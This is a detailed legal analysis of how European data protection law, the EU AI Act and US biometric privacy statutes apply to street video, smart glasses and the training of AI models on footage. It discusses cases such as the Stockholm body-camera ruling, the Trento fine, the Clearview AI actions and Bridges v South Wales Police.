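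SL's defence relied on the difference between two articles of the GDPR. Article 13 covers data collected from the person and requires notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere and often allows the controller to give notice later, or not at all if notifying people would take disproportionate effort. SL argued that the passengers had not provided anything, so Article 14 applied.

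In December 2025 the CJEU held in *Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten v AB Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025) that Article 13 of the GDPR governs data collected by body cameras. The CJEU's press release, *GDPR* (2025), explains that data can be collected directly from a person who does nothing and does not know it is happening. Article 14 applies when a controller obtains data from another source. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes the court's concern that a different reading would permit hidden surveillance. Storstockholms Lokaltrafik could still provide notice in layers, with the most important information on a sign.

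Before this ruling, the court had suggested in *Ryneš* that a camera owner might rely on an exception when informing people would take disproportionate effort. That exception applied to data not obtained from the person, but the court now treats observing people with a camera as collecting data directly from them. A company that films a busy street therefore cannot use the size of the crowd as a reason for not informing people.

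### When a picture becomes biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It does not cover an ordinary picture of a face. According to Recital 51, part of the law's explanatory preamble, photographs count as biometric data only when processed by specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication.

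The EDPB sets three conditions for data to count as biometric data under Article 9. The data must concern physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, they must result from specific technical processing, and the purpose must be to identify a person uniquely. Software that estimates shoppers' age and gender to choose a billboard advertisement falls outside Article 9 if it makes no templates to single anyone out. Article 9 does apply if the software measures their faces so that another billboard can recognise them, even if nobody learns their names.

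Whether person re-identification involves biometric data therefore depends on how it matches people. Matching them by gait probably does, because gait is a behavioural characteristic. Matching them by a red coat probably does not, though the operator may learn just as much about where they went.

Where the rule applies, a hotel that wants to recognise VIP guests who have consented must also get consent from every other guest whose face the system scans, even if it deletes their templates immediately. An operator also cannot argue that people made their biometric data public by walking past. The US Supreme Court took almost the opposite view of the driver in *Knotts*. European courts have also reviewed police use of facial recognition, notably in *Glukhin v. Russia* and the British *Bridges* case.

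Whether footage counts as biometric data depends on how it is processed and why, so a company can store thousands of hours of recognisable faces without holding biometric data. Anyone with the footage and suitable software could create templates later. The EDPB warns that a database of raw images may be at least as great a threat as a database of templates. It advises deleting the raw images, but the law's strictest protection begins only when someone makes the templates.

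### Cameras that move

The EDPB wrote most of its guidance for cameras that stay in one place. A pedestrian can read a sign before she enters a shop, but the area a robotaxi films moves with the car. She would have to read a notice on its door as the car passes, and by then the cameras have recorded her. Stockholm's ticket inspectors could inform passengers more easily because they met them face to face.

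Requests for copies are harder too, as Waymo's form shows, because a pedestrian is less likely to remember a passing car than a shop she visited. A company could find her more easily by searching all its footage for her face, but that would require making biometric templates of everyone else in it. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone who makes a request. This protects other bystanders, but in practice it leaves many people without access to footage of themselves.

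The EDPB says that drivers who want dashcam evidence in case of an accident should not constantly record traffic and people near the road, because the chance of a crash is too remote to justify it. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held that a driver's continuous dashcam recording had broken data protection law, since a camera could save a short clip when it detected an impact. The court nevertheless allowed the driver's footage of a collision as evidence, which gives German drivers a reason to keep recording despite the rule.

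France legislated in advance for cameras whose footage is analysed by software. Its data protection regulator had argued in 2022 that people could not in practice object to such analysis in public, so these systems often needed specific legal authority. A 2023 law, passed before the Paris Olympics, allowed trials at large events of software that detects situations such as abandoned objects and crowd surges, but prohibited facial recognition. This approach sets clear limits before the software is used, but it can only cover uses that legislators have thought of. The German court could apply general principles to a device that legislators had not planned for, though only after the recording had taken place.

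The EDPB says that the GDPR does not apply to a car's parking-assistance camera if it is set up so that it collects no information about people, including licence plates. A car that records the street to train a driving model usually cannot avoid the GDPR this way, because the footage has to show how pedestrians behave.

Smart glasses are harder for bystanders to notice than any of these. In its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, the EDPB warns that the glasses allow nearly invisible recording and can pick up conversations the wearer is not part of. It also worries that people will change how they behave in public because someone nearby might be filming. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* reports that the board wants bright lights, sounds or voice cues to show when glasses are recording. According to *EDPB says smart glasses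 makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026), manufacturers cannot leave their own GDPR duties to wearers.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner has gone further. According to Krempl (2026), *Smart Glasses and the GDPR*, the commissioner sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use of the glasses in public unless Meta improves their design and default settings. In the commissioner's view, wearers lose the household exemption if they film uninvolved people or allow Meta to train AI on their recordings. The argument about training is stronger, because improving a company's products is not a household purpose. The argument about filming is harder to reconcile with the EDPB's example of a tourist, whose holiday video will almost certainly include strangers. The best distinction is that people can see her camcorder, but the decision in *Ryneš* depended on where the camera pointed, not on whether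 anyone noticed it.

Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, separates recording from processing and storage. Glasses that briefly analyse a street sign to translate it do less harm than glasses that save a video of everyone beneath it. The distinction matters under Article 8, since *Peck* treated live viewing differently from a permanent record. The GDPR still applies to the glasses, however, because it covers the processing of personal data even if nobody stores the data. In a survey that Bitkom commissioned, 43 per cent of Germans aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76 per cent did not want others to record them with smart glasses.

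Governments disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on the glasses, citing gaps in the protection of bystanders. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that safeguards were needed but said she was confident in current law. Meanwhile, member states are backing changes to the GDPR that could make it easier for companies to train AI on footage from the glasses.

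## European rules on training models with footage

Suppose a European city installed cameras at 100 junctions to manage traffic. A developer wants to train a vision-language model, and the city offers it two years of recordings, about 1.75 million hours of video. A woman who crosses one of these junctions on her way to and from work would appear in the footage roughly 900 times.

The city probably should not have two years of footage to offer, since managing traffic rarely requires keeping recordings for more than a few days. If the city kept the footage without a good reason, it would have to delete the recordings and start again, this time telling people that it saves some clips for training. If it had a good reason, such as a long study of accidents, the city and the developer would still have to meet several conditions before anyone trained a model.

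### A new purpose for old footage

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. The city's answers would depend on what the developer wants to build:

| Factor | A model that times the city's traffic lights | A general model for sale worldwide |
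|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both serve local traffic | Weak, since most buyers have no connection with the city |
| Context, including people's relationship with the controller | People may expect a city to improve its signals | Few would expect their commute to go into a private product |
| Nature of the data | Daily routines, and sometimes signs of health or religion | The same |
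| Possible consequences for the people recorded | Small if the model only counts and times vehicles | Hard to predict, since buyers choose the uses |
| Safeguards | Blurring, short clips and restricted access | The same, plus limits on what buyers receive and do |

No single factor is decisive. In 2022 the CJEU applied the test to Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a separate database to run tests and fix errors. The court found a concrete link between the two purposes because errors in the database could disrupt the service customers paid for. It also held that Digi could not keep the copy after finishing the tests. The ruling supports a city that uses footage to improve its own traffic lights, but it offers little support to a city that supplies footage for someone else's product.

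If the new purpose is incompatible, the city needs either the consent of everyone in the footage, which it cannot get, or a law that permits the reuse. The GDPR presumes, however, that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. A university studying road safety could rely on this presumption more easily than a company developing a commercial model, although privately funded research can also qualify.

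A public authority also needs a legal basis for what it does with footage, and Italy's data protection regulator has enforced this requirement against several towns. In February 2026 it fined a Sicilian town €4,000 for using video surveillance to enforce traffic rules without a sufficient legal basis, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Comune di Mazara del Vallo*. A town that needs specific authority to fine drivers using its own cameras cannot safely assume that it may give the footage to a software company.

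The closest decision to the city's offer came from the same regulator in January 2024. Trento, in northern Italy, had taken part in MARVEL, an EU-funded project to develop software that could detect crowds and crimes. ANCE's *Garante; NO all’intelligenza artificiale che viola la privacy* (2024) explains that the project used footage from the city's existing security cameras and sound from microphones. The regulator fined Trento €50,000 for this and a second project. It found that the city had no adequate legal justification, had shared data unlawfully and had not anonymised them sufficiently, according to Digital Watch's *Italian municipality fined €50,000 for data privacy breach in AI use*. GRC World Forums reports that Trento also had to erase the data, although the regulator accepted that it had acted with good intentions.

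Cities may still be able to share footage for research after the Trento decision. EU funding and a public-safety purpose were not enough in that case, but the regulator noted that scientific research was not among the council's official tasks, so a city with a clearer legal mandate and better anonymisation might have succeeded.

A company that films streets in order to train a model does not have to pass the compatibility test, because training is its original purpose. Robotaxi and robotics companies can therefore avoid the test by mentioning training in their privacy notices before they start recording, but they still have to be specific. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to expect details such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the company plans to sell it. For example, "improving our products" would be a poor description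 of a model that other companies will use to analyse crowds.

### The developer's own legal ground

Even if the city is allowed to share the footage, the developer needs its own legal ground for using it, and will almost certainly choose legitimate interests. In December 2024, responding to a request from Ireland's regulator, the EDPB said that AI developers can use this ground if they pass the same three steps as a camera owner.

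The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. The EDPB's examples include building a conversational assistant or a system that detects fraud, and a model that understands traffic would probably qualify. The second step, necessity, is harder to satisfy. Using personal data is unnecessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that doesn't involve any. The developer must also show that it needs as much personal data as it plans to use.

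Milestone kept only about 1.3 per cent of its footage. If the city picked 1 per cent of its clips at random, the developer would receive about 17,500 hours, and the woman would appear in them about nine times instead of 900. The city should make this selection before handing anything over, so the developer never has a searchable archive of the rest. Random selection may miss rare events such as collisions, so the developer could reasonably ask for extra clips of these.

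Necessity also affects whether the developer may keep faces visible. Uber argues that a driving model needs to detect where pedestrians are looking. That may be true for a car approaching a crossing, but a model that counts lorries from a camera on a lamp-post does not need visible faces.

The third step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests of the people in the footage. The EDPB warns that using location data can seriously affect people and that large-scale, indiscriminate collection may make them feel watched. People's reasonable expectations matter too, and a developer cannot create them just by mentioning training in its privacy policy. The woman at the junction has no account with the developer and has probably never heard of it, which counts against the developer.

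If the interests of the people filmed outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing personal details with fake ones, waiting before training so that people have time to object, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. These safeguards help the developer's case only if they go further than the law already requires.

Few court rulings test how this works in practice. In the best-known one, from May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on content that adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The posts included photographs, some of them showing people who had never used Meta's services. But the users had chosen to publish their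 posts, so the court's reasoning is much less helpful to a developer that uses footage of people in the street, who made no such choice.

Since the ruling on Stockholm's ticket inspectors, a company that films a crowd itself must inform people when it records. A developer that receives the same footage from a city falls under Article 14 of the GDPR instead, and can argue that informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB interprets this exception strictly, and the developer would still have to publish the information. The city must also tell people about the new purpose before it starts sharing the footage. Signs at the junctions would inform the people filmed better than a page on an unfamiliar company's website.

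### Sensitive details in ordinary street scenes

Two years of traffic video will show people entering a mosque, carrying banners at a protest or leaving an addiction clinic. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal matters such as religion, political opinions or health unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions.

In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Applied literally to street video, this rule could make it unlawful to collect a city's entire archive because of one clip of a worshipper at a mosque door.

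The EDPB's guidance on cameras is less strict. It does not treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as health data in itself, and applies Article 9 when an operator uses the footage to infer something sensitive. This reading is more practical, because nobody could run a street camera under the stricter one. But vision-language models make it harder to apply. If the developer's software writes the caption "a man in a wheelchair enters a dialysis centre", the developer has turned an incidental detail into searchable text about someone's health. Developers could reduce this risk by leaving out cameras near clinics and places of worship, and by setting the captioning software to omit such details.

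The Cologne court took another approach in the Meta case, holding that, for people who appeared in other users' posts, the prohibition took effect only when they asked Meta to remove the data. A bystander in traffic video would rarely know to make such a request.

### After training

A developer that keeps the footage after training a model still holds personal data and must respond to objections and requests for erasure. People have rights over the model only if it also contains personal data.

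Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and statistical relationships between them. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule, because a model's parameters can absorb information from the training data that someone may later be able to extract. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant risk both of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

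Regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people from a model. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that only a company's employees can reach. The developer might point to how it filtered its data, training methods that limit the influence of any single example, and tests of the model's resistance to attacks. These attacks include membership inference, which tries to discover whether a particular example was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct examples. Passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the testers tried. If the developer can't show that the model is anonymous, a regulator can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

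A model that outputs the number of cars at a junction should pass the anonymity test more easily than one that generates video, because a number can hardly reveal someone's face. However, the test protects only people in the training data. A model could reveal nothing about the people in its training footage and still be very good at following other people from camera to camera. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to make inferences about people who were not in the training data. Those people have rights against whoever uses the model on them, but the test does not limit what the model can do.

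If the model is not anonymous, the woman can object to the developer's use of her data, or ask for erasure if the training was unlawful. If she objects, the developer must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. In practice, it may be unable to find her in the footage without searching for her face, and it can't remove her from the model's parameters as it would delete a file. For this reason, a waiting period before training is the most useful of the EDPB's suggestions, provided the city announces it at the junctions. The woman could then tell the city when she usually crosses, and the city could leave out the clips from those times.

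A regulator that finds the training unlawful can fine the developer or order it to erase the affected data. If erasing only that data is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The EDPB says that regulators may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining the model.

How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the developer uses it, the unlawful training counts against the developer when it relies on legitimate interests again. A transport company that buys the same model must make its own enquiries, for example about where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. It will have trouble defending itself if it ignored a published decision against the seller.

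If the developer made the model anonymous, however, the unlawful training should not make the model's later use unlawful under the GDPR. A developer could therefore break the law in training a model, anonymise it, and supply it to customers to use freely. Regulators can still penalise the original training, but the people in the footage would have no data protection claim over the model itself.

### What the AI Act prohibits

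The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates AI products and their use. It generally does not apply to research and development before a product goes on the market, so most rules on training with footage still come from the GDPR. But one of the Act's prohibitions restricts how companies collect images.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means using software to collect material in bulk. It is untargeted if the software takes whatever faces it finds instead of looking for particular people. The rule was evidently aimed at face search companies such as Clearview AI. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever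 is higher.

Each part of the definition excludes some street video. A robotics company that records pavements with its own machines is not scraping the internet or anyone's CCTV. The city's developer receives CCTV footage but uses it to train a traffic model, not to build a facial recognition database. A company that matches people by their coats or the way they walk does not need facial images. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude systems that harvest faces to train models that generate pictures of fictitious people, because those models do not recognise anyone.

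There are good reasons to keep the ban narrow, since a broader one could stop developers from teaching cars to notice pedestrians. But because the ban depends on the kind of database a company builds, a driving company could lawfully gather more faces than a face search company ever scraped, as long as it does not turn them into a means of recognising people. If it later ran facial recognition over its archive, the GDPR's rules on biometric data would probably stop it sooner than the AI Act's Article 5, since lawyers could argue about whether processing a company's own recordings counts as scraping.

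Article 5(1)(h) restricts what police may do with live video. It prohibits them from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which means comparing the faces or bodies of people passing a camera with a database, without their involvement and without significant delay. There are exceptions when such use is strictly necessary to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
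- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police may use these exceptions only if national law permits it, and only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but must apply within 24 hours and delete the results if the authority refuses.

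The Act is less strict about searching stored footage for a face. It classes this as a high-risk use, and police generally need authorisation within 48 hours. They may not search without any link to a crime or a missing person. In *Chatrie*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court worried most about retrospective searches. A large training archive would make such searches easier, and searching it for a red coat would not count as biometric identification.

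The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that this includes systems for law enforcement, which were due to come under the rules in August 2026. Developers' postponed duties include documenting where their training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection, which matters when footage is reused. The ban on scraping and the limits on live identification are already in force.

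Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amending law also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias in AI systems. This could help a developer check whether its model misses pedestrians with darker skin more often than others, because the check requires sensitive information about the people in the footage.

### The training-data summary

Under Article 53, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission's template for the summary covers the types of data, such as text, images and video, and the main sources, including public datasets, scraped websites and data from the company's own users.

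The woman at the junction might learn from a summary that a model's developer used licensed traffic video. The summary would not list every camera or show whether she appears in the footage. A journalist or regulator could make more use of the summary, for example by asking a named supplier which cities it bought footage from.

Many models that learn from street video don't need a summary, because only general-purpose models require one. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used a large amount of computing power to train it and it can generate language, images or video. A large vision-language model could meet that definition, but a model that only steers a car or counts cyclists would not. The models that depend most on recording people in the street are therefore the least likely to have a summary.

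### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package's changes to the AI Act are now law, but its changes to data protection are not. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text.

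The new Article 88bis in the Council's version states that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Member states opposed an earlier version in April, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the matter was closed. They reversed their position within six months, so the text could easily change again.

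Privacy campaigners see the article as a blanket permission. In noyb's *AI*, the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that AI companies' profits would usually outweigh people's right to privacy. The group adds that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, already apply. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), however, points out that the balancing test remains because it is part of the legitimate interests ground.

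Cornelißen's reading fits the GDPR better, and the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a possible ground for training. noyb is right that the safeguards add little, and an article specific to AI might encourage courts to side with developers in close cases.

The proposal on sensitive data would make a bigger difference for street video. Cornelißen explains that a training set could contain small amounts of sensitive data that developers had not set out to collect. Developers would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, prevent the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching others. This would remove the risk that one clip of a worshipper makes a whole archive unlawful. But it might discourage developers from looking very hard, since they would have to delete only what they found.

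The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for everyone just because one party could link it to a person. The Council refused. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White links the refusal to objections from the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor. Part of the idea survives in a proposed Article 25a on pseudonymised data, from which a controller has removed identifying details that it keeps elsewhere. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. The CJEU had moved in this direction in September 2025, in a case about written comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors.

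Under Article 25a, the city could keep its original recordings and give the developer a copy with blurred faces and licence plates. The developer could then argue that the GDPR does not apply to its copy. The strength of that argument would depend on what else the footage showed, since a familiar coat or a route that ends at a front door can still identify someone. In Milan, a company owned by the city claimed to have anonymised the data from its AI traffic cameras, which recorded pedestrians and cyclists. Italy's regulator disagreed and fined the company €9,000 in April 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data anonymization and the risk of the DPO being an executor* (2025).

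## Facial recognition lawsuits and what they regulate

The GDPR can apply to any footage that someone could use to identify a person. American biometric laws are much narrower. They regulate the measurements that software takes from a face, not the filming itself. Even so, lawsuits under these laws have led to settlements of hundreds of millions of dollars, and of more than a billion in Texas.

### Illinois and Texas

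The Illinois General Assembly (2008) limited BIPA to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry", along with information based on these that a company uses to identify someone. The Act excludes photographs and descriptions of a person's height, weight or hair colour. The compliance software firm Enzuzo points out that gait is on neither list.

Before a company collects any of these identifiers, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data, and must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. No company can get a written release from everyone on a pavement, so in practice BIPA bars private companies from making biometric templates of people in a crowd. The law does not apply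 to state and local agencies, or to contractors while they work for those agencies.

Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that the person doesn't have to show any further harm. This rule is important for bystanders, who would struggle to prove harm under the privacy torts.

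The same court increased companies' potential liability in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant whose staff had to scan a fingerprint to see their pay slips. The court held that every scan was a separate violation, although the company had estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by amending the law so that a company that repeatedly takes the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, as Inside Privacy explains. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to cases already under way when the amendment passed, a result that Password Protected (2026) calls a victory for businesses.

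If the company with cameras on a shopping street had set them up in Chicago and made templates of 50,000 people who each walked past 20 times, *Cothron* would have exposed it to claims of $1 billion, at $1,000 a violation. The amendment cuts this to $50 million, which is still more than most companies would risk for a training set. Larger classes can still claim billions of dollars. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against a class action over its Photos app. The headline figure equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

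Texas passed a similar law in 2009, but it does not require written consent, and only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The state brought no case until 2022, when it sued Meta over a Facebook feature that had suggested names for faces in photographs. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years and to notify the attorney general of activities that might fall under the law. Google settled for $1.375 billion in May 2025, but that sum also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much was for faces and voices. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and Google did not have to change its products.

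Both Texas settlements are larger than any in Illinois, where Facebook paid $650 million, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million, according to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026). But in Illinois one person with a lawyer can start a case, while Texans had to wait 13 years for an attorney general who wanted to bring one, and the money went to the state.

### Suits over a training set

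In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Researchers had shown that commercial face analysis made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and IBM hoped that more varied examples would reduce these errors. IBM added measurements to each photograph, including distances between points on the face. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, found that their pictures were in the set, and in 2020 they sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the set, including Microsoft and Amazon.

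IBM argued that BIPA excludes photographs and information derived from them. A federal judge in Illinois disagreed and let the main claims proceed because the suit concerned the face measurements, not the pictures. Other judges have mostly taken the same view. Under IBM's reading, a company could avoid BIPA by photographing people first and measuring their faces afterwards.

Microsoft and Amazon won on different grounds in Seattle in October 2022, when Judge James Robart held that the plaintiffs' living in Illinois was not enough to bring the companies' downloads of the set under BIPA. An Illinois statute normally applies only to events that happen "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A contractor in Washington and an intern in New York had downloaded the set for Microsoft, and Amazon's employees had also downloaded it outside Illinois. Both companies said they had found the pictures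 unsuitable and had not used them. Because he ruled on where the downloads happened, Robart did not have to decide whether training on the measurements would have been unlawful.

The decision leaves a large gap for datasets. A developer who downloads street footage from Chicago and measures the faces in California has a good territorial defence, unlike a company that runs both the cameras and the measuring software in Chicago. Developers can less easily avoid data protection law by moving their computers, though the Clearview cases show that it is hard to enforce abroad.

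Robart had also limited what counts as profiting from biometric data. In 2021 he dismissed a claim that Microsoft had broken BIPA by using the measurements to improve its own products. In his view, the Act's ban on profiting covers companies that give others access to biometric data for something of value, or sell products that effectively contain such data. On this reading, selling a model trained on faces does not count as selling biometric data unless buyers can extract that data from it.

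### Clearview AI in American courts

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and makes a biometric template of each face. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives images of similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends or politics. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

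The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in 2020. Clearview replied that the First Amendment protected it because it analysed public pictures and published what it found, much as a search engine does. Putting a photograph online, however, does not publish the geometry of the face in it. In 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson accepted that making templates of that geometry had some connection with speech, but she held that BIPA did not target any message and that its consent rule was a justified way to protect people's control over their biometric data.

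The parties settled in May 2022, so no appeals court reviewed this reasoning. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. It also lets Illinois residents opt out and bars the company from selling to state and local police in Illinois for five years. Police elsewhere could remain customers. Because Meyerson relied on the particular danger of biometric data, her ruling is more useful to a state that wants to require consent for templates than to one that wants to require consent for training in general.

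People across the country also brought class actions, which a federal court in Chicago combined. Clearview had too little money to pay a large judgment, so the two sides agreed to an unusual settlement. If the company were sold or listed on a stock exchange, the class would receive the value of a 23 per cent stake. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview's valuation of $225 million in January 2024 made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

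Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement" and criticises it for turning victims into shareholders. People in Clearview's database could hope to receive more if the company sold access to more faces. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that class members would effectively have to endorse the activity they had sued over. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors.

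The Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement in July 2026 because of how the parties had divided the money. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, yet nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one. The lead lawyers had replaced all eight original class representatives after they refused the deal. The judges thought that paying people with an uncertain equity stake could be fair when the alternative was probably bankruptcy, and that the class did not need an order changing Clearview's business.

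The case went back to the trial court, but whatever happens there, the ten-to-one ratio roughly indicates how much a biometric statute is worth. People without a state claim relied mainly on unjust enrichment, the principle that nobody should keep a benefit gained unfairly at another's expense. The judges called that claim "speculative" and noted that Clearview had only analysed pictures that were already public. A bystander outside Illinois whose face a company measured from street footage would have the same difficulty.

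### Fines that Clearview has not paid

European regulators have fined Clearview without needing a special biometric law. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied with the French regulator's order. The Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. It found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. It also treated the codes Clearview makes from photographs as biometric data, according to the law firm Hunton.

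Clearview has no office in the EU, so each national regulator can act, but only for people in its own country (heise online, *Clearview*). The fines are also hard to collect, because Clearview has no obvious European assets to seize and American courts do not usually enforce foreign penalties. PPC Land reports that the company has ignored about €100 million in fines and continued operating.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview AI. The Dutch regulator said it was considering whether it could hold directors personally responsible, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where executives could face prison. The Dutch regulator also warned local organisations that they could expect heavy fines if they used Clearview. This threat is more credible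 because those organisations have offices and bank accounts in the Netherlands. It can keep Clearview's product out of Europe, but it does not remove European faces from the company's database.

In Britain, the dispute has so far been about whether the regulator had the power to act. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal cancelled both decisions in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

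Foreign companies come under British data protection law if their processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) interprets "monitoring" broadly. The term can cover software that automatically collects, sorts and stores data so that someone, possibly another company, can later use them to profile a person, even if no human watches anyone. The law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) notes that the judges compared this to CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it records.

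If that interpretation stands, a foreign company could come under British law by storing searchable footage of London streets, even if no one has searched it yet. A developer that keeps clips only to train a traffic model could reply that neither it nor its customers intend to profile anyone. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

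### Police searches for faces in public

BIPA does not apply to the police, so the leading cases on facial recognition in the street come from Europe. South Wales Police used cameras on vans to scan passing faces and compare them with a watchlist, usually of several hundred people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras while shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the software almost immediately deleted the template of anyone who did not match.

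In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the police had interfered with Bridges's private life without an adequate legal basis. The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police's data protection assessment was also flawed. But the court did not ban the technology, and it agreed with the lower court that the two deployments had been proportionate, so better rules could make the same scans lawful.

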